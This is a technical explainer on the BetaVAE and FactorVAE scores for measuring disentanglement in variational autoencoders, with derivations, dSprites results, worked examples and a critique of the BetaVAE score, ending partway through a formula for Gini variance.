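# The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores: two measures of disentanglement in variational autoencoders

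## What are the two scores trying to measure?

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores measure how close a neural network's internal code for images comes to being disentangled. The network is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into a short list of numbers, often ten, and rebuilds the image from that list. Researchers would like each number in this code to represent one property of the scene, such as horizontal position or size, and they call such a code disentangled. Both scores require images whose true properties are already known.

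*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced the BetaVAE score, and *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) introduced the FactorVAE score as a replacement for it. The papers also introduced the similarly named β-VAE and FactorVAE, which are methods for training a VAE. The scores are tests that anyone can run on any encoder, regardless of how it was trained.

### The VAE and its two variants

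*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder takes an image $x$ and returns a probability distribution over codes, $q(z|x)$. The decoder takes a code $z$ and returns a distribution over images, $p(x|z)$. Each entry of the code is called a latent dimension. The encoder usually gives each latent dimension $j$ a bell curve with its own mean $\mu_j(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$, which represent a best estimate and its uncertainty. Researchers normally use the vector of means, $\mu(x)$, as the representation of the image.

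Training also needs a prior, $p(z)$, a fixed distribution that the designer chooses in advance and towards which training pulls the codes. The standard choice is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, with no dependence between dimensions. Averaged over the images, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for an image departs from the prior, and is zero only when they match. A latent dimension can carry information about the images only if its mean varies between images or its spread shrinks. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that either change raises the KL term. If the gain in reconstruction does not outweigh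 this increase, the dimension collapses, meaning that its mean stays near 0 and its standard deviation near 1 for every image, so it carries almost no information about them.

The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a weight β, normally greater than 1. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues conjectured that a tighter limit on information and a prior with independent dimensions would together push the encoder to use separate dimensions for separate properties.

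The FactorVAE training method leaves the original objective alone and subtracts a further penalty,

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, $q(z_j)$ is the distribution of one entry taken alone, and γ sets the strength. The divergence is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the latent dimensions are statistically independent of one another. Kim and Mnih preferred it because a large β also penalises the information that the code holds about the image, and they saw no need to give that up.

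### Generative factors and the dSprites images

A generative factor is a property that varies across a dataset and helps to fix what each image looks like. Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind ordinary photographs, so researchers test disentanglement mostly on synthetic pictures. The standard set is the one that Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, released, and which the early papers call 2D Shapes. A program drew a single white shape on a black background, 64 pixels square, and varied five factors:

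| Factor | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Shape (square, ellipse, heart) | 3 |
| Scale | 6 |
| Orientation | 40 |
| x-position | 32 |
| y-position | 32 |

Every combination appears exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (The files list colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white.) The full grid makes the factors independent, so knowing a sprite's size doesn't help in guessing its position. Factors in real data are seldom independent. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) give the example of fruit, where type and colour are different ideas but knowing one helps a great deal in guessing the other. Matthey and colleagues described dSprites as a "unit test", the programmer's term for a small check on one piece of behaviour, which fairly describes its scope.

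### The working definition

Both papers credit their definition of disentanglement to *Representation Learning*, a review of the field by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012). Higgins and colleagues describe a disentangled representation as one where single latent dimensions are sensitive to changes in single generative factors and relatively invariant to changes in the others. For example, if a heart in a dSprites image moves to the right and nothing else changes, one entry of $\mu(x)$ should change while the rest stay nearly constant.

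Bengio and colleagues described disentangling more loosely, as learning representations that separate the explanatory sources of the data. They contrasted this goal with building invariant features, which discard variation that is irrelevant to the task. They recommended disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical, because people rarely know in advance which variation will matter. The later wording, which ties single dimensions to single factors, is narrower and much easier to test.

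Carbonneau and colleagues separate two properties that people often confuse. Modularity means that each latent dimension responds to at most one factor, and compactness means that each factor occupies a single latent dimension. A code can be modular without being compact. For example, an angle stored as one number has to jump somewhere, because 0 and 2π are the same direction, whereas a sine and a cosine together vary smoothly all the way round. The β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on dSprites appeared to encode rotation this way, using two latent dimensions. The working definition requires modularity but leaves open whether a code must also be compact. *L-VAE* (2025), which introduces a VAE that learns its own β, accordingly uses both scores to measure modularity and other measures for compactness.

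Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentanglement has no agreed formal definition. Kim and Mnih called their own definition simplistic because it doesn't allow for correlated factors or hierarchies among them. They defended it as a first milestone that existing methods had not yet reached.

### Why independent dimensions are not enough

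The total correlation penalty makes it tempting to treat disentanglement as another word for statistical independence. A small example shows the mistake. Suppose that images vary in two factors only, position $a$ and size $b$, and that these are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. The code $(a, b)$ is disentangled. Now take the code

$$z_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

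These two numbers are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve, so the total correlation is zero in both cases and no statistic computed from the codes alone can tell the two apart. Yet moving the object changes both $z_1$ and $z_2$, and so does resizing it. (Locatello and colleagues proved a general version, in which any code with independent dimensions has infinitely many thoroughly entangled counterparts with the same distribution.)

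An encoder can also produce independent latent variables that are useless as a code. If it ignored the image and always returned the prior, its total correlation would be zero. This is why Kim and Mnih describe low total correlation as necessary for disentangling but not sufficient.

Higgins and colleagues made the same point with two older techniques. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the pixels vary most, and its components are uncorrelated. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components that are statistically independent. Neither has any particular reason to settle on position or size. The team kept ten components from each on dSprites and computed the BetaVAE score:

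| Representation | BetaVAE score |
|---|---|
| ICA | 42.0% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| PCA | 84.9% |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.2% |

ICA did no better than raw pixels, which fits the argument, although its result varied by more than ten points either way and memory limits forced the team to fit it on two shapes at a time. PCA fits the argument less well, because this linear method beat the ordinary VAE by 23 points. It probably did so partly because it captures position well. In a separate test, a linear classifier recovered the exact x-position from the PCA components about 61% of the time, against 52% for the β-VAE. Evidently, uncorrelated components can happen to line up with some factors in a particular dataset. The argument from independence is only that nothing guarantees they will.

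### Both scores test the encoder

Both scores are calculated in a similar way. The tester picks a factor, such as scale, and gathers images that agree on scale but differ at random in everything else. The tester then encodes the images and keeps the means $\mu(x)$. If some latent dimension tracks scale alone, its mean should barely change across these images, while the means of other informative dimensions vary. A simple classifier predicts the fixed factor from this pattern, and its accuracy is the score. For the BetaVAE score, the classifier's input is the average absolute differences between codes. For the FactorVAE score, it is only the index of the latent dimension that varied least, after correcting for differences in the dimensions' overall spread.

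*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes definitions based on the generator from those based on the encoder. A generator-based definition tests whether the size of the drawn object stays the same when one latent dimension is fixed and the others vary. An encoder-based definition tests whether the latent dimension stays the same when the true size is fixed and the other true factors vary. Both scores are encoder-based and don't use the decoder. A high score is therefore no direct evidence of how changing one latent dimension affects what the decoder draws, which is what a latent traversal (a row of images decoded while changing one dimension) shows.

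Both scores require a model with an encoder. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) raises this problem for generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by competing against a second network. Most GANs have no encoder, but Higgins and colleagues could score one, InfoGAN, because it includes a network that infers part of the code from the image.

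Because the scores use the means of the encoder's distribution, a model can do well on its training penalty and still have dependent dimensions in the representation being scored. FactorVAE training penalises dependence among codes sampled from that distribution, which include noise that the means leave out. Locatello and colleagues found that as β increased in β-VAE models, the total correlation of the sampled codes fell while that of the means rose substantially. FactorVAE models showed a milder form of the same effect. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) proves for the Gaussian case that the total correlation of the means can be arbitrarily large while that of the samples stays bounded. This can happen because a nearly collapsed dimension may copy another dimension through tiny changes in its mean, and much larger random noise hides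 the copy in the samples but not in the means.

### Why researchers wanted a number

When Higgins and colleagues wrote their paper, there was no general method for quantifying disentanglement. Reconstruction quality, which every VAE already reports, is a poor substitute. The restriction on information that encourages disentangling also removes fine detail, so well-disentangled models often produce blurrier images than entangled ones. Blurrier images don't reliably indicate better disentanglement either. Higgins and colleagues found that as β increases, disentanglement rises and then falls, because a code with too little capacity has to combine several factors.

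Researchers could also inspect latent traversals by eye and judge whether each row changed one thing. Kim and Mnih objected that human judgement was too slow and too subjective for comparing methods reliably, since this would mean inspecting a great many rows across several starting images, random seeds and stages of training. They accepted that there was no alternative at the time for data without known factors. Visual inspection still has some value. On dSprites, Higgins and colleagues found that the values of β they would have chosen by eye closely matched those chosen using the BetaVAE score. But these are very simple images, and the people judging them knew which five factors to look for.

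### Keeping the scores apart from the models

Carbonneau and colleagues remark that new measures of disentanglement are often introduced with a new training method, to highlight benefits that existing measures miss. Both scores were introduced this way, and in both papers the new method did well on the new score, which is a reason for some caution about the original comparisons. Each score can still be used to evaluate other models. Kim and Mnih computed both scores for both β-VAE and FactorVAE, and on dSprites their best β-VAE had a FactorVAE score of 0.81, while their best FactorVAE had 0.89.

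*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses both scores to evaluate VAEs, and *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) applies the FactorVAE score to flow matching, a technique that generates data by gradually transforming random noise. Carbonneau and colleagues tried to clear up the naming by calling the BetaVAE score "Z-diff" and the FactorVAE score "Z-min Variance", the second specifically to avoid confusion with the FactorVAE model. The older names remain in use, often with "metric" in place of "score".

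## How is the BetaVAE score computed?

The BetaVAE score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the factor shared by pairs of images, using only how much each latent dimension differs between the two images in a pair.

### The procedure

Suppose that the images have $K$ known factors. Higgins and colleagues build a single example for the classifier in five steps:

1. Choose a factor $y$ at random from the $K$ factors, for instance scale.
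2. Draw two scenes that have the same value of $y$, and draw all their other factors independently.
3. Render each scene as an image, encode both images, and keep the means $\mu(x_1)$ and $\mu(x_2)$.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two means in each latent dimension.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $L$ pairs for the same $y$, then average the differences.

In symbols, factor $k$ of the second scene in pair $l$ is

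$$v_{2,l}^{(k)} = \begin{cases} v_{1,l}^{(k)} & \text{if } k = y,\\ \text{a fresh random draw} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the classifier's input is

$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big|\mu(x_{1,l}) - \mu(x_{2,l})\big|.$$

The vector $d$ has one entry for each latent dimension, and its label is $y$. The two images within a pair must have the same value of the factor, but that value can differ between pairs. For example, a batch for scale might contain two small shapes followed by two large ones.

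The tester repeats all this many times, choosing a new $y$ each time, to build a training set and a separate test set. The classifier has a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each factor, and the softmax function turns its outputs into probabilities:

$$p(y = k \mid d) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot d + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(w_j \cdot d + b_j)}.$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The classifier predicts the factor with the highest probability, and the BetaVAE score is the percentage of test examples it classifies correctly. With ten latent dimensions and four factors, this classifier has only 40 weights and four biases.

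*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016) used an earlier version of the score, in which the two images in a pair differed in only one factor and the classifier had to predict which one. Its input came from a single pair, without averaging. In the 2017 version, every factor except the chosen one varies, so a latent dimension that tracks scale has to stay constant while the shape's position and rotation change. This is closer to the working definition of disentanglement.

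### Why differences, and why a linear classifier?

Higgins and colleagues took differences to reduce the variance of the classifier's inputs and their dependence on the particular images. The average of the raw codes would approach the average code of the whole dataset whichever factor the pairs shared, because the shared value changes from pair to pair. Signed differences would not reveal the shared factor either, because they average to zero in every dimension. The absolute difference measures how much a dimension changed within a pair, and its average depends on which factor the pairs shared.

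Averaging over $L$ pairs reduces the effect of chance matches. dSprites has only six scales, so two random images have the same scale one time in six. From a single pair, the classifier can't distinguish a chance match from a scale that was deliberately held fixed. With ten pairs, the probability that the two images in every pair have the same scale by chance is about one in 60 million.

The classifier is linear because a more flexible one might do the disentangling itself. If a code mixed position with size, a neural network could learn to separate them, and the score could be high even though the encoder had not disentangled them. Higgins and colleagues therefore chose a classifier with a low VC dimension, which means it can fit only simple patterns of labels. They also took the success of such a simple classifier as a sign that the code is interpretable.

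This safeguard is only partial because a linear classifier still takes a weighted sum of several dimensions, and *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) points out that this operation can itself unmix a code. Kim and Mnih similarly objected that a factor could correspond to a combination of dimensions rather than a single one.

It is also unclear how much the restriction to linear classifiers matters in practice. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, scored the same dSprites models with different classifiers. The average score was 77.6% with a linear classifier, 78.8% with a small neural network and 80.2% with a random forest (a collection of decision trees). A linear classifier from another software library reached 80.7%, so changing the software mattered at least as much as allowing nonlinearity. Fil and colleagues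 saw these results as contradicting the original argument for linearity. A more cautious reading is that taking absolute differences and averaging them already provides most of the nonlinear processing needed, so a flexible classifier can add little.

### An example with three factors

As an example, suppose three factors are each uniform on $[0,1]$, and a perfect encoder copies each factor into its own latent dimension. If the chosen factor is the first, one pair of scenes might be $(0.2, 0.9, 0.4)$ and $(0.2, 0.3, 0.8)$, which gives the absolute differences $(0, 0.6, 0.4)$. Another pair might be $(0.7, 0.1, 0.5)$ and $(0.7, 0.2, 0.3)$, which gives $(0, 0.1, 0.2)$. The average over the two pairs is $(0, 0.35, 0.3)$.

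With more pairs, the entries for the free factors settle near 1/3. The gap $t$ between two independent uniform draws has density $2(1-t)$, so its expected value is

$$\int_0^1 2t(1-t)\,dt = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The expected inputs are therefore:

| Factor shared within each pair | Expected input $d$ |
|---|---|
| First | (0, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Second | (1/3, 0, 1/3) |
| Third | (1/3, 1/3, 0) |

A classifier can solve this by giving each factor a large negative weight on its own dimension:

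$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -30 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & -30 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & -30 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = (0, 0, 0).$$

For the input $(0, 1/3, 1/3)$, the outputs are $0$, $-10$ and $-10$, and the softmax gives the first factor a probability of about 0.9999. Replacing $-30$ with $-3$ would lower this probability to 0.58, but the prediction would still be correct, and accuracy depends only on whether predictions are correct.

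A real VAE usually has more latent dimensions than there are factors, and the classifier has to learn from the labelled examples which dimension goes with which factor. It can give a collapsed dimension a weight of zero. If the encoder stores rotation in two dimensions, the classifier can put negative weights on both, so the BetaVAE score doesn't penalise a code for lacking compactness.

The encoder doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose the first latent dimension is $v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_2$, so it responds half as strongly to the second factor as to the first. The expected inputs become $(0.17, 0.33, 0.33)$, $(0.33, 0, 0.33)$ and $(0.37, 0.33, 0)$. The smallest entry is still at the position of the fixed factor, and with enough pairs the same weights give an accuracy of practically 100%. The score reaches its maximum once the classifier can reliably tell the factors apart, even if the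 dimensions don't each respond to only one factor.

### The original experiment

Higgins and colleagues ran the test on dSprites with four factors: x-position, y-position, scale and rotation. A classifier that guessed at random would therefore score 25%. They left out shape, and Fil and colleagues suspect this was because the β-VAE handled it poorly, since the original latent traversals all show much the same outline. When Fil and colleagues added shape in their own replication, every model's score fell. The average for a β-VAE with β = 4 dropped 14.6 points, from 89.1% to 74.5%, while the score expected by chance dropped only five points, from 25% to 20%.

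The original team trained the classifier with Adagrad, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.01. They measured accuracy on 5,000 test samples. In the results below, the last column rescales each score $s$, in percentage points, to $(s - 25)/75$, expressed as a percentage, so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100. Carbonneau and colleagues mention this kind of correction because chance is $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of factors the tester includes.

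| Representation | BetaVAE score | Rescaled for chance |
|---|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% | 100 |
| DC-IGN | 99.3 ± 0.1% | 99 |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23 ± 0.1% | 99 |
| PCA | 84.9 ± 0.4% | 80 |
| InfoGAN | 73.5 ± 0.9% | 65 |
| Plain VAE | 61.58 ± 0.5% | 49 |
| Raw pixels | 45.75 ± 0.8% | 28 |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14 ± 2.5% | 26 |
| ICA | 42.03 ± 10.6% | 23 |

The top row is a check on the test itself, using the true factor values in place of the code. DC-IGN (the deep convolutional inverse graphics network) is semi-supervised, so its training uses advance knowledge of the factors. The β-VAE matched its score without that knowledge, a result Higgins and colleagues understandably emphasized. The β-VAE also scored nearly 38 points higher than the plain VAE.

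### What the baselines say about the scale

An untrained VAE with random weights scored 19 points above chance, probably because the factors change the pixels by different amounts. Two shapes with the same x-position overlap more often than two shapes in unrelated positions, and even a random network tends to give similar codes to similar images. The overall size of the differences between codes therefore helps reveal which factor the pairs shared. Raw pixels contain the same information and scored about the same.

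In this experiment, the untrained network scored about 45%, well above the 25% expected by chance. Training the plain VAE added only 17 points, bringing its score to 61.58%, so an untrained copy of the same network is a better reference point than chance. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) applies the same kind of control to recent vision models, using other measures, on dSprites and two similar benchmarks. In two of the six pairings of a model with a benchmark, whether the trained or the random network scored higher depended on how the factors were encoded.

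The PCA result is harder to explain, because the ten components accounted for only 60.8% of the variance in the images, yet they scored higher than both InfoGAN and the plain VAE. A limited code could still score well. If the classifier could always recognise a shared x-position or y-position from the code, but had to guess at random between scale and rotation, it would be right on the half of the examples that concern position and on half of the rest, or 75%. If it could tell scale from rotation 70% of the time, it would reach 85%, almost exactly PCA's score. (If only one factor were missing from the code, the classifier could identify it by elimination and score 100%, a failure that the FactorVAE score repairs.) It is uncertain whether PCA got its score this way, but its strength on position is consistent with this explanation.

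PCA has done worse on other measures. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, trained a model to predict each factor's value from the code and examined which latent dimensions its predictions depended on. With a linear predictor, PCA scored 0.29 on their disentanglement measure (from 0 to 1) and a plain VAE scored 0.67. They used rendered teapots instead of dSprites, so the images may account for some of the contrast.

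PCA may also have more in common with VAEs than its use as a simple baseline suggests. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) presents evidence that VAE training favours locally perpendicular directions, like those PCA finds. Across repeated training runs of the same β-VAE on dSprites, the runs closest to this arrangement had higher disentanglement scores. A good result for PCA on dSprites is therefore plausible. But a score in the 70s or low 80s on this dataset is weak evidence that a neural network has learned something special, because PCA, a linear method that long predates deep learning, can do as well.

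### Discarding the lower half of the scores

Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different random starting points and scored each copy three times, with a newly initialised classifier each time. They then discarded the lowest 15 of the 30 scores, so the figures in the table describe only the top half. Their 2016 paper used the same rule. They explained that they wanted to control for outliers, because a few experiments had diverged during training, meaning that the optimisation had failed.

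Discarding the lower half of the scores is a crude way to handle the real problem of failed runs. It removes half the scores whether or not half the runs failed, and it selects them by the quantity the experiment is supposed to measure. It also favours erratic methods over steady ones. Suppose one method scores 99% in half its runs and 65% in the other half, while another scores 85% every time. The steady method has the higher average, 85% against 82%. Discarding the lower half raises the erratic method's average to 99%, with no visible spread, and leaves the steady method's at 85%.

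Something close to this appears in the replication by Fil and colleagues, who kept all their runs. These are their results for the same four factors:

| Representation | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 89.1% | 15.8 | 95.2% |
| PCA | 89.0% | 3.9 | 89.9% |
| ICA | 83.9% | 2.2 | 84.1% |
| Plain VAE | 82.4% | 5.8 | 81.4% |

The β-VAE and PCA are level on the mean, but the β-VAE leads by about five points on the median, which gives little weight to a bad run. Fil and colleagues used only four random seeds, so none of these numbers is precise, but the original rule would have hidden the β-VAE's large spread. The "± 0.1%" beside its 99.23% describes the variation among only the scores that the rule kept, so it gives little indication of how a new training run would score.

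Discarding low scores can't explain every difference between the two studies. It can only raise an average, yet the original figure for the plain VAE was about 21 points lower than the one Fil and colleagues obtained without discarding anything. Some other difference in the set-up must be responsible. The original 42% for ICA probably reflects a poor fit more than the quality of the method, since Fil and colleagues found that careful tuning of its settings was crucial.

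### Predicting the values of the factors

Higgins and colleagues ran a second test to check the first. They trained a linear classifier to predict the actual value of each factor, this time including shape, from the code of a single image. For example, it had to predict which of the 32 x-positions the shape occupied. They acknowledged that this test doesn't measure disentanglement directly, but argued that a disentangled representation should make the task trivial.

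| Representation | Shape | Scale | Rotation | x-position | y-position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.33% | 16.67% | 2.50% | 3.13% | 3.13% | 11.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 39.44% | 25.33% | 6.09% | 16.69% | 14.39% | 20.39% |
| Plain VAE | 41.55% | 24.07% | 8.00% | 16.50% | 18.72% | 21.77% |
| PCA | 43.38% | 36.08% | 5.96% | 60.66% | 60.15% | 41.25% |
| β-VAE | 50.08% | 43.03% | 20.36% | 52.25% | 49.50% | 43.04% |

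The β-VAE had the best average of all the models tested, but 43.04% is far from trivial. The paper names DC-IGN, with 40.03%, as the close runner-up, but PCA was closer, trailing the β-VAE by less than two points here, compared with 14 points on the BetaVAE score. The plain VAE was barely better than its untrained copy.

A code can score 99% on one test and 43% on the other because the tasks are so different. To get a high BetaVAE score, the classifier only has to detect that some dimension moved less than usual, and it can use an average over many pairs. A classifier that predicts a value has to pick one of up to 40 options from a single image, and a guess that is off by one step counts as wrong. Rotation is especially hard to predict. A square looks almost the same after a quarter turn, and the β-VAE's rotation dimensions repeated with that symmetry, so a classifier could hardly have used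 them to tell which of the four orientations was the true one.

Eastwood and Williams saw no need for classes and preferred to predict the values as continuous quantities. They also thought the BetaVAE procedure "unnecessarily cumbersome", because a model that predicts the factors already shows which latent dimensions it uses for each one, without any specially drawn pairs. The original value test didn't check which dimensions its classifier used. The classifier could use all of them at once, so a factor spread across the whole code scored as well as one stored in a single dimension. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, addressed this by matching each factor to a different latent dimension and measuring how well that dimension alone predicts the factor's value.

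## How does the FactorVAE score differ, and what does it repair?

The FactorVAE score replaces the linear classifier of the BetaVAE score with a table of counts. From each batch of images, the table uses only which latent dimension varied least when the tester fixed a factor. Kim and Mnih designed the score to correct three faults in the BetaVAE score. The most serious is that an encoder can leave out one factor completely and still score 100%.

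### Faults in the BetaVAE score

The BetaVAE score can change with the classifier's optimiser, starting weights and number of training steps. When Kim and Mnih scored one trained β-VAE under different settings, the score kept rising as the classifier trained for longer. They settled on 10,000 steps because each evaluation already took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. A low score can therefore come from a classifier that needed more training as well as from an entangled code. Fil and colleagues considered the number of pairs, $L$, more important than the classifier or the optimiser.

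Better software can largely fix the training problem, so this fault alone would hardly have justified a new score. Fitting a linear softmax classifier is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck at a false optimum, and any solver that runs to completion should give nearly the same answer. Kim and Mnih suggested using a less noisy solver, and Locatello and colleagues later computed the BetaVAE score with a standard logistic regression routine.

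Kim and Mnih also found a linear classifier unintuitive, because it can recognise a factor from a combination of dimensions when the aim is to find one dimension for each factor. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) simulated a code with three dimensions, each of which copied one of two factors at random, with a different pair of factors for each dimension. The BetaVAE score was 0.9967 even though every dimension mixed two factors. Fixing a factor reduced the differences in two of the three dimensions, and which two depended on the factor, so the classifier could tell the factors apart.

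The FactorVAE score would be lower for this code. Each dimension would have the lowest variance equally often for two different factors, so a classifier given only the index of that dimension could be right at most about half the time. For a rotated code, *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) similarly reports a BetaVAE score of 0.96 and a FactorVAE score of 0.34, close to the 0.33 it reports for a random code.

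### How a missing factor goes unnoticed

The remaining fault arises when the code leaves out a factor. Suppose there are $K$ factors, and the code has one latent dimension for each of the first $K-1$ but no information about the last. If the tester fixes an encoded factor $k$, the entry $d_k$ of the classifier's input is 0, while the other entries are close to a typical size $c$. If the tester fixes the missing factor, every entry is close to $c$.

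A linear classifier can recognise all $K$ of these patterns. Its outputs before the softmax, which are called logits, can be

$$s_k = -a\,d_k \;\text{ for } k < K, \qquad s_K = b, \qquad \text{with } a > 0 \text{ and } -ac < b < 0.$$

When the tester fixes an encoded factor, that factor's logit is 0. The other encoded factors have logits of $-ac$, and the missing factor has a logit of $b$. Both $-ac$ and $b$ are negative, so the classifier chooses the right factor. When the tester fixes the missing factor, every encoded factor has a logit of $-ac$, which is smaller than $b$, so the classifier chooses the missing factor. Its accuracy is 100%, although the code contains nothing about the missing factor.

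For a numerical case, take the three perfectly encoded factors from the earlier example, each uniform on $[0,1]$, and add a fourth factor that the encoder ignores. The typical size is $c = 1/3$. With $a = 30$ and $b = -5$, the logits are:

| Factor the tester fixed | First | Second | Third | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | **0** | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| Second | −10 | **0** | −10 | −5 |
| Third | −10 | −10 | **0** | −5 |
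| Missing | −10 | −10 | −10 | **−5** |

The largest logit in each row is in the correct column. Real inputs fluctuate around 1/3, but the classifier still recognises the missing factor as long as every entry stays above $5/30 = 1/6$. If the tester averages 64 pairs, the standard deviation of each entry is about 0.03, so an entry would have to fall more than five standard deviations below its mean to cause an error. If the typical sizes differ between dimensions, the classifier can use a different $a$ for each.

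Removing the bias terms from the classifier wouldn't help. The missing factor could have a small negative weight $-\varepsilon$ on every dimension instead of the constant $b$. Its logit would be $-\varepsilon(K-2)c$ when the tester fixed an encoded factor and $-\varepsilon(K-1)c$ when the tester fixed the missing one. With at least three factors and $\varepsilon(K-1) < a$, every prediction would still be correct.

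*Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* explains the fault by saying that the classifier can attribute the remaining factor to the remaining latent dimensions. The proof shows that the classifier doesn't need any remaining dimensions, because it identifies the missing factor by elimination and would do so equally well if the code had only $K-1$ dimensions. Better training can't solve this, because a well-trained classifier is more likely to find these weights.

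Kim and Mnih found a real case on dSprites. Their β-VAE used only three latent dimensions, which captured x-position, y-position and scale, but not orientation. They left shape out of the test, as Higgins and colleagues had done, so there were four factors. The model's BetaVAE score was still 100%.

A model with no information about rotation could therefore have matched the β-VAE's original result of 99.23%. The separate test of factor values is better evidence that the original model encoded some rotation, because the model scored well above chance on rotation there. According to *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019), this fault often makes the BetaVAE score overestimate disentanglement.

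### The FactorVAE procedure

Kim and Mnih kept the idea of fixing one factor and looking for the dimension that stays still. Their score has eight steps:

1. Encode a large random sample of images, and calculate the standard deviation $s_j$ of the mean $\mu_j(x)$ in each latent dimension $j$. Remove the collapsed dimensions.
2. Choose a factor $k$ at random, and choose one value for it.
3. Draw $L$ images that all have this value, and let every other factor vary at random.
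4. Encode the images, and divide each dimension's means by $s_j$.
5. Calculate the variance of each dimension across the $L$ images.
6. Record the index of the dimension with the smallest variance, together with $k$. This pair is one vote.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 many times. Count the votes in a table $V$, where $V_{jk}$ is the number of times that dimension $j$ had the smallest variance when $k$ was the fixed factor.
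8. For each dimension, predict the factor with the most votes. The score is the proportion of votes for which this prediction is correct.

In symbols, the index recorded in step 6 is

$$j^* = \arg\min_j \frac{\mathrm{Var}_l\big[\mu_j(x_l)\big]}{s_j^2},$$

and the classifier in step 8 is

$$C(j) = \arg\max_k V_{jk}.$$

The whole batch shares one value of the factor, unlike in the BetaVAE procedure. For example, every image in one batch for scale might contain a shape of the smallest size, while every image in the next batch for scale might contain a shape of the largest size.

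The majority-vote classifier needs no optimiser. Its input is one of a few indices and its output is one of $K$ factors, so the most accurate rule is to predict the most frequent factor for each index. Apart from ties, the same votes always give the same classifier. Kim and Mnih used 800 votes, each from a batch of 100 images, which took a few seconds.

*Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) calculated the score with the same numbers and described the votes as a contingency table, the statistician's name for a table that counts combinations of categories. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) used 800 votes to build the table and another 800 to test it. Fresh votes are a sensible precaution, because a table can fit chance patterns in the votes that built it. With four factors and ten dimensions that carried no information, a table of 800 votes would get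 roughly 31% of its own votes right, but only 25% of new ones. (Kim and Mnih describe both scores as error rates, but the numbers they report are accuracies, so higher is better.)

As an example of a vote table, suppose that three dimensions perfectly encode x-position, y-position and scale, and that orientation is missing. Out of 800 votes, 200 come from each factor:

| Dimension with the smallest variance | x-position | y-position | Scale | Orientation | Prediction |
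|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 67 | x-position |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 67 | y-position |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 66 | Scale |

When the tester fixes orientation, no dimension stays still, so which of the three has the smallest variance is a matter of chance. The table never predicts orientation, so it gets 600 of the 800 votes right and the score is 75%. The BetaVAE score for the same code would be 100%, because the linear classifier can detect that all three dimensions are moving, while the vote table receives only the index of one dimension.

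The FactorVAE score doesn't measure compactness, even though it uses only the index. If two dimensions both track orientation, they split the votes for orientation, but both still predict orientation, so every prediction is correct. Carbonneau and colleagues confirmed this with simulated codes. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were both 1.0 when each factor occupied two or four identical dimensions, and when each angle was stored as a sine and a cosine.

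Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, say that the FactorVAE score detects whether factors line up with single dimensions and that the BetaVAE score does not. That is fair for codes that mix factors within a dimension. But they also want each factor to be related to only one dimension, and the FactorVAE score doesn't check this.

The procedure can also handle latent variables whose values are categories, where an ordinary variance would make little sense. For these, Kim and Mnih used a definition of variance due to the statistician Corrado Gini:

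$$G = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} d_{ij},$$

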